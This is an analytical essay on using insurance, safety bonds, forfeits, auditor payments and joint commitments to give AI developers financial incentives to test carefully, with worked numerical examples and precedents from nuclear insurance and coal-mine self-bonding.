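Insurance raises the same problem in its familiar form. Suppose the developer buys a policy that covers the whole $5bn. The insurer's expected payment is $100m after careful testing and $500m after hasty testing. Ignoring the insurer's expenses and profit, the developer's expected gains depend on the terms:

| Terms of the policy | Gain with careful testing | Gain with hasty testing | Better choice |
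|---|---|---|---|
| Full cover, $500m premium for everyone | $360m | $400m | Haste |
| Full cover, premium matches the testing | $760m | $400m | Care |
| Full cover for $100m, but no payment if the insurer proves hasty testing | $760m | $300m | Care |
| Developer pays the first $500m, $450m premium for everyone | $400m | $400m | Either |

If every developer pays the same premium, the insurer expects developers to rush and charges for that risk, so a careful developer cannot recover the cost of testing. Basing the premium on how much a developer tests restores the incentive to test. Refusing claims from careless developers also restores it, as long as the insurer can prove carelessness and the developer can cover the loss itself. The $500m deductible works without monitoring, but the developer must have $500m, which brings back the problem of limited assets.

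A developer with few assets will not buy such a policy voluntarily. Without insurance, the company with $300m expects to pay at most $30m in damages, which is less than even the $100m premium for a careful developer. A legal requirement to insure would make it pay for the risk in advance, and it would then choose to be careful if the premium depended on its testing.

### When insurers reduce harm

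*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages. Its author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an AI insurer that did not fund the research. He finds that regulation by insurance has the most potential where companies cannot pay for the harm they cause, where competition pushes them to cut corners, or where their leaders are overconfident. In a race to build powerful systems, he argues, the developer most willing to move fast probably also underestimates the danger most.

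Insurers can do more to improve safety when a rare disaster would hurt outsiders than when the victims are customers, because customers can avoid unsafe products. Evidence from pollution insurance fits this pattern. Trout reports that cover for frequent, minor pollution seems to increase harm or reduce it only slightly, while cover for serious events such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to reduce it.

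Insurers also give more attention to a few large customers than to many small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100m get disproportionate attention. Insurers that specialise in one industry tend to do better, as do mutuals, which are owned by their policyholders and share the benefit of preventing losses with them. An insurer with no competitors has more reason to pay for safety research, because no rival can take its customers with lower premiums once the research has made those customers safer.

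The worst outcome is an insurer that reduces payments without reducing harm. Some cyber insurers have hired lawyers who help companies keep damaging information out of court. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, which leaves fewer ways to avoid paying other than preventing accidents. Under negligence, a dominant insurer might discourage safety research, because a better standard of practice would make its other customers look careless.

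### Insurers or paid auditors

Several lawmakers have chosen to rely on private auditors instead. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest developers to hire licensed organisations to audit their risk management. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five such organisations, whose certificates would help companies in court. LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own auditors under these plans. It argues for compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer would stand to lose its own money if it misjudged the risk.

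If an auditor charges $1m and approves a hastily tested system that later fails, its reputation may suffer somewhat, but it keeps the fee. An insurer that provides $500m of cover loses $40m more on average if it mistakes a hasty developer for a careful one, so it has a strong reason to examine the developer closely.

However, developers would usually choose their insurers too. Insurers that want to enter a new market may undercharge to win customers and collect data. A developer might also prefer whichever insurer asks the fewest questions. Insurance has an advantage over auditing only if the insurer keeps enough of the risk to lose significant money from its mistakes, and has enough money to pay claims.

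Insurers or investors could force AI developers to accept independent audits, according to Fortune (2026). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief whose new institute promotes such audits, expects that companies buying AI models may also demand them (Fortune, 2026). An insurer would still have to check that the auditors had enough access to find problems.

### What insurers offer in 2026

Insurers have become more cautious about AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many US insurers, has offered them optional general liability clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. Some specialist products do cover AI, such as Munich Re's insurance for systems that perform worse than promised. Insurers can price that risk much more easily than the risk of a cyberattack by a frontier model, because they can test the system repeatedly.

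CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes the retreat mainly to a lack of information. Insurers cannot see which models their customers use, how customers manage those models, or whether they have the safety controls they describe. CSIS warns that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and that insurers still cannot verify customers' security well enough to improve it.

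Catastrophic cover is even scarcer. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that a few might offer several hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6–10% of the limit, compared with 0.05–0.5% for typical cyber policies. He expects that insurers would probably not offer more than about $500m. If a $2bn policy were available at those rates, the hypothetical developer would pay $120m–$200m a year, while its expected claims with careful testing would be about $13m.

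### A mandate that insurers could meet

A poorly designed requirement to insure might therefore achieve little, or stop all releases because nobody would sell the policies. Trout compares two designs:

| | Weak mandate | Strong mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and users of AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Mostly small and frequent | Specified catastrophes |
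| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
| Exclusions for catastrophes | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Insurance from the developer's own subsidiary | Allowed | Forbidden |

The ban on insuring through a subsidiary matters because a subsidiary that insures only its parent has little reason to challenge it. Trout also wants insurers to have a high financial-strength rating. To solve the shortage of cover, he would encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and would threaten to make the insurance industry provide cover jointly if developers did not. Developers could lend engineers who understand the systems to the mutual.

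The mutual would give developers a reason to monitor each other, but it would also concentrate risk. If the same attack method defeated several developers' safeguards at once, the claims would arrive together, and the members who had to replenish the fund might be the ones facing them. The mutual would need outside reinsurance or catastrophe bonds to stay solvent in that case.

### The nuclear precedent

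American nuclear power faced a similar shortage in the 1950s, when no insurer would cover a power plant. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which now provides two layers of cover. Each operator buys about $500m of private liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all reactor operators contribute afterwards, up to a fixed amount per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16bn. The Act limits their liability to that total.

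American Nuclear Insurers, which covers only the nuclear industry, provides the private layer of insurance. According to Trout, it employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adjusts each plant's premium based on its inspection rating. This shows that an insurer can monitor a dangerous technology that has had few accidents, but how much safety the insurer added is unclear because federal regulators were inspecting the same plants.

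The shared layer gives each operator a reason to worry about the others, as Friedman's proposal would for AI developers. But there are dozens of reactors in the United States and only a handful of frontier AI developers, so each developer would bear a much larger share of the same loss.

The federal government also once sold operators an indemnity, a promise to cover liabilities beyond their insurance. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, criticises how the government set the fee. It multiplied the plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, so an operator could not reduce the fee by running the plant more carefully.

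### Government disaster insurance

Trout proposes a government insurance programme for AI disasters that private insurers cannot cover. Any developer training a model above a certain computing threshold would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The government would estimate how much harm various disasters would cause, and experts, including the developers, would be surveyed regularly on how likely each one is.

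Nobody can check most of those probabilities later, so the survey would pay participants using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how the others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. A participant that expects most others to be honest earns the most on average by being honest too.

Developers would still want to understate the risks, because high estimates raise their fees. Trout would ignore a developer's answer when setting that developer's fee and make sure most participants were independent experts. He would also fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. But honesty is only one possible equilibrium, and Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

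The fee can reward careful testing only if it depends on how each developer tests. In Trout's sample question, experts estimate how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. If they considered nothing else, careful and hasty developers that used the same computing power would pay the same fee, which is his criticism of the nuclear fees. The experts would have to know how the hypothetical developer tested to charge it $100m for care and $500m for haste.

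Part of the revenue would fund safety research that developers could share. Under the formula Trout recommends, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each gave $1m, the project would receive $16m, including $12m from the government. If a single developer gave $4m, the government would add nothing. The formula favours research that several developers find useful, but it also rewards a company that splits its contribution among several names, so the government would have to check who was really paying.

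## Waivers, bailouts and races between developers

A safety bond or an insurance policy ensures that money is available after a failure, but a government still has to decide to collect it. By then, payment cannot improve the testing done before release. A government that considers only future consequences may therefore waive payment to avoid ruining a company that hospitals and banks depend on. Economists call this a commitment problem, and it makes the government's threat to collect less believable before release.

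### What an expected waiver costs

To the developer, a forfeit that the government waives is like a failure that nobody verifies. If it expects a waiver half the time, the forfeit therefore has to double to $1bn, as it did when investigators could verify only half of failures. If *w* is the expected chance of a waiver, the condition is:

*F* ≥ $500m / (1 − *w*)

| Expected chance of a waiver | Smallest forfeit |
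|---|---|
| 0% | $500m |
| 25% | $667m |
| 50% | $1bn |
| 75% | $2bn |
| 90% | $5bn |

Raising the forfeit may not work, because a larger forfeit is more likely to ruin the company, which makes the government more likely to waive it. Suppose every $100m adds five percentage points to the chance of a waiver. The government would then collect a $1bn forfeit half the time, or $500m on average, which is just enough. It would collect a $1.5bn forfeit only a quarter of the time, or $375m on average, so the larger forfeit would be a weaker deterrent. A bailout has the same effect as a waiver, because a company that forfeits $500m and then receives a $500m rescue grant has lost nothing.

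A government does have a reason to enforce the forfeit, because other developers are watching and may test hastily if it doesn't. Each developer that switches from careful to hasty testing costs society $360m. If ruining the failed developer would cost the public $2bn in lost services, enforcement is worthwhile only if it prevents hasty testing of at least six later releases. With only a handful of frontier developers, that many releases could take years.

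The government can make its threat more believable by making it less destructive. If the company is still worth at least $500m, the government could take that amount in newly issued shares, so that the owners lose money while the systems keep running. Charges for minor incidents are also easier to enforce than one very large forfeit, because a government can collect $60m without closing the company.

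### Customers that withhold an earned payment

A holdback creates the opposite danger, which is that the customer may refuse to pay money the developer has earned. After three years without a serious failure, the customer owes the developer $500m. To avoid paying, it might claim that a brief outage counted as a serious failure, or that the developer had hidden an incident.

Suppose the developer expects a 20% chance that the customer will wrongly refuse to pay. Careful testing then raises the developer's expected income by only $32m, less than the $40m it costs, so the developer tests hastily. A careful developer would also lose $98m on average to wrongful refusals, so it would want a higher price.

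The customer can profit even from a dispute it is sure to lose. If a lawsuit takes two years and the developer discounts future money at 10% a year, $500m paid at the end of the case is worth about $413m to it today. The developer would accept any settlement above that, so the customer could save up to $87m by threatening to delay.

Escrow removes the gain from delay if the money earns enough interest for the developer. But if the customer gets the money back after a failure, it still gains by alleging one. If the contract sends the money to victims instead, the customer has no reason to invent a failure, but after a real one, the customer and the developer could both gain by denying it and splitting the $500m. A neutral adjudicator therefore has to decide whether a failure occurred, using evidence that neither side controls.

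An adjudicator can apply a fixed trigger, such as losses of at least $100m, more predictably than a clause about "unsafe" behaviour. But, as with catastrophe bonds, a fixed list of triggers will miss some failures. *FHI Report: Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, which considers agreements made before AI transforms the conditions they were meant for, recommends that the parties agree in advance to accept some later decisions, made with better knowledge, and set standards to limit those decisions. A safety contract could fix the sum and the deadline but let an arbitrator decide whether an unfamiliar event was as serious as the listed ones.

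Two of the legal tools in the same report could weaken a forfeit. Impossibility doctrines release parties from their obligations when circumstances change dramatically, and renegotiation clauses release them in the expectation that they will agree on new terms. A developer facing a $500m payment would have a strong incentive to argue that circumstances had changed, so the contract should specify which changes would release the developer.

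### Coal companies that guaranteed their own clean-up

US coal mining is an example of regulators accepting a promise instead of collateral. A 1977 federal law requires coal companies to restore the land they mine and to guarantee the cost in advance. It also lets states accept a self-bond, which is the company's own promise to pay. According to *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, only companies with a record of financial soundness could self-bond, and only for up to a quarter of their net worth.

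Three of the largest coal companies went bankrupt between August 2015 and April 2016. Cohn (2018), in *Now Is the Time to End Self-Bonding*, a report for a network of community groups that opposes the practice, lists what they had promised:

| Company | Self-bonds at bankruptcy | Self-bonds in Wyoming, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | Over $655m | $411m |
| Arch Coal | $486m | $486m |
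| Peabody Energy | $1.2bn | $727m |

Cohn puts the total at $2.3bn, GAO cites a federal figure of about $2bn, and Insurance Journal (2016) reported roughly $3.6bn based on securities filings.

In 2015, Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified for self-bonding and ordered it to replace its $411m self-bond, but the company went bankrupt before doing so. Federal rules required a company that no longer qualified to provide other security or stop mining. According to GAO, Wyoming let the mining continue without a valid guarantee because officials thought a working company was more likely to restore the land. In exchange for not enforcing its order, the state received a priority claim to $61m, about 15% of the self-bond. Alpha replaced the self-bond about 17 months after the order, as part of its bankruptcy settlement.

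Cohn describes the regulator's position as a dilemma, because a struggling company has to use its remaining cash as collateral for a new bond, and demanding one can hasten the bankruptcy that the regulator fears. Alpha cited the demands from Wyoming and West Virginia when it filed for bankruptcy. Taxpayers would have had to pay for the clean-up if the companies had closed, so the threat of closure gave the companies leverage over the states.

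Wyoming's leniency may have been sensible by then. All three companies eventually agreed to replace their self-bonds, and Cohn reports that the main operators in the Powder River Basin, a large coalfield, replaced $2.5bn of self-bonds in 2016 and 2017, mostly with surety bonds. The bigger mistake was to let the companies self-bond until they were in trouble. Their accounts had shown little sign of it. On leaving bankruptcy, Peabody cut the stated value of its land and coal from $10.3bn to $3.8bn. The parent companies of Peabody and Arch had also not qualified for self-bonding, but the firms qualified by submitting the accounts of subsidiaries.

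In a related scheme, the public did have to take over the companies' debts. Some coal companies self-insured against claims from miners with black lung disease. Alpha had posted $12m of collateral for those claims when it went bankrupt, which left a public trust fund to pay an estimated $494m in benefits, according to GAO.

An AI developer that promised to pay a $500m forfeit from its own funds would in effect be self-bonding. A serious failure that triggered the forfeit could also drive away customers and investors, leaving the developer less able to pay. A regulator should therefore take collateral before release, while the developer can afford it and the public does not yet depend on the system.

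### A race for a $600m prize

Competition raises the forfeit further by making haste more valuable. Suppose the first developer to release a new kind of system wins an additional $600m, perhaps because early customers rarely switch. If hasty testing raises the hypothetical developer's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, it brings an expected $120m on top of the $40m saved on testing. The forfeit must then satisfy:

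0.08*F* ≥ 40 + 0.20 × 600 = 160

The required forfeit rises from $500m to $2bn, or to $4bn if the developer expects a waiver half the time. Even a five-point advantage in the race would raise it from $500m to $875m.

With a smaller forfeit, developers can end up in a race that none of them wants. Suppose two equal developers each have a 50% chance of winning if they test in the same way, and a hasty developer has a 70% chance against a careful one. With a $1bn forfeit, a developer's expected gain changes as follows, compared with both testing carefully:

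| | Rival tests carefully | Rival tests hastily |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tests carefully | $0 | −$120m |
| Developer tests hastily | +$80m | −$40m |

Each developer does better by testing hastily, whatever its rival does, so both test hastily and each ends up $40m worse off than if both had been careful. A regulator could remove the advantage of haste by forbidding either developer to release before a fixed date. If careful testing could finish by then, the original $500m forfeit would again be enough to deter hasty testing.

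### When a rule binds only one company

A rule that covers some companies and not others can reduce safety even when the companies aren't racing each other. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it, such as for medical use. Each invests in the system's safety, and each extra unit of safety costs more than the last. They share the revenue, which grows with safety in the simplest version of the model.

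In their main numerical example, the system reaches a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. If a regulator then requires the specialist, but not the general developer, to reach 0.49, safety falls to 0.49. The general developer can stop investing, because it knows the specialist will have to make up the difference. With the revenue split equally, the model gives these results:

| Minimum safety required | Safety from the general developer | Final safety | General developer's gain | Specialist's gain |
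|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.49 from the specialist only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.5 from the general developer, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

In this example, safety falls only slightly, but the specialist loses almost all its gain. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule backfires in this way however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. A rule that requires the specialist to provide at least the unregulated level of safety cannot backfire.

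Requiring both companies to invest more can leave both better off. Each would gain if both did so, but neither can trust the other to do it unless regulation requires it. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies ask for regulation.

The result depends on safer systems earning more revenue. In the running example, the victims are outsiders, so the companies would not gain from stricter rules for both. But they would still have an incentive to leave safety work to someone else. If only the hospital owed the forfeit for a medical system, the company that built the underlying model could cut its own testing. A regulator should therefore divide the forfeit among the companies whose care affects the risk.

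### Rewards and penalties in a simulated race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) uses evolutionary game theory, in which participants tend to copy whoever is doing better. Pairs of developers race through an average of 100 rounds towards a large prize. Safe developers pay a cost in each round and advance at speed 1. Unsafe developers pay nothing and advance at a higher speed, *s*, but risk a disaster that wipes out everything they have earned.

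The results depend on the chance of disaster, *p*:

- If *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*), safe development spreads without any help.
- If *p* is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), developers as a group would do better to be safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- If *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, developers as a group do better by taking the risk.

If unsafe developers are 50% faster, the middle range runs from about 33% to 78%. Han and colleagues then let safe developers give up some of their own speed to slow down unsafe rivals or speed up safe ones. In the middle range, penalties usually reduce unsafe development more than rewards do, and they can work even if they slow the punisher as much as the offender. Rewards help only if they speed up the recipient more than they slow the giver.

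Very effective penalties discourage unsafe development even when the risk is low enough for the group to benefit from speed. Rewards do not have this drawback, so Han and colleagues favour rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when it is clearly high.

The model's definition of acceptable risk is hard to apply to AI because it counts only the developers' gains and losses. If unsafe developers were four times as fast, even a 50% chance of disaster would be acceptable under this definition. A regulator that also counted harm to the public would want developers to work safely even when the risk of disaster was much lower. The model's incentives also come from rival developers and change a developer's speed instead of its money, so the results cannot show how large a forfeit should be.

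### How to pay auditors

*Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) adds auditors to this race. Good auditors catch 60% of unsafe developers and poor ones catch none, but good auditing costs more. The government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones, but developers know their auditor's quality before they decide whether to be safe. An auditor that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the speed of a safe developer.

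In the model, paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch fails to reward good auditors. Developers behave safely when they face a good auditor, so that auditor catches nobody and earns no bounty. Auditors then learn to stop investing in better methods, and developers return to unsafe work.

Bova et al. find that it works better to pay every auditor and take the payment back from any that miss unsafe behaviour. A good auditor then earns its payment by deterring unsafe work, even if it never catches anyone. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of good auditing. Some auditors still occasionally become complacent, and setting the payment too high leads to excessive regulation where the risk is low.

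The scheme works only if the government can discover what auditors missed. In the model it always does, but in the running example it might learn of a mistake only from a serious failure. Suppose good auditing costs $1m more and ensures careful testing, while a poor auditor's client tests hastily. The poor auditor would lose its payment only 10% of the time, so the payment would have to be at least $10m to make good auditing worthwhile. The commitment problem also applies here, because the government would have to be willing to reclaim the money.

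Bova et al. also compare the auditors with a government regulator that catches the same share of unsafe developers. The regulator prevents more unsafe development, but it also slows companies whose risks are low. Auditors slow these companies less because they stop investing in detection when it cannot deter anyone. This advantage matters less when disasters also hurt outsiders. If that harm equals 20% of a new system's benefits, excessive regulation is no longer an important concern in the model.

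### Two promises made in 2026

AI companies have also made promises with no payment attached. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the policy originally committed the company to stop developing and deploying more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place first. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment.

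In the new policy, Anthropic attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on several developers, not just Anthropic. According to GovAI, the company argues that it would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider. The policy now sets out both Anthropic's own plans and what the whole industry would have to do to keep the risk low.

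The race example gives this argument some support. Suppose only the winner releases a system. If both developers test hastily, the chance of a serious failure is 10%. If one pauses, its hasty rival wins and the chance is still 10%. But if one stays in the race and tests carefully, the chance falls to 7.6%, because the careful developer wins 30% of the time. Competition can therefore justify dropping a promise to pause without justifying less careful testing.

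Critics objected to the loss of a firm commitment. In a forum discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that the company now relies on its own judgement about whether the benefits of a release outweigh the risks. He also credits the earlier versions with stronger safeguards and with leading OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar frameworks.

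Anthropic could change the policy because it had made the promise to itself. Breaking the pledge would have cost it $2bn if it had deposited that sum with a neutral party and agreed to forfeit it. But a company that expects its rivals to race ahead is unlikely to make such a deposit alone, though it might do so under a contract that took effect only once its main competitors had signed too.

On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a joint promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

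A joint promise answers part of Anthropic's objection, since each signatory can expect its main American competitors to accept the same costs. But Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that the promise does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so the companies could meet it with very different amounts of care. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* notes that the text allows the measures to become law later. Until then, if an auditor finds that a company's controls do not work, the board committee is supposed to make sure the company fixes them, but the company owes nothing if it fails to do so.
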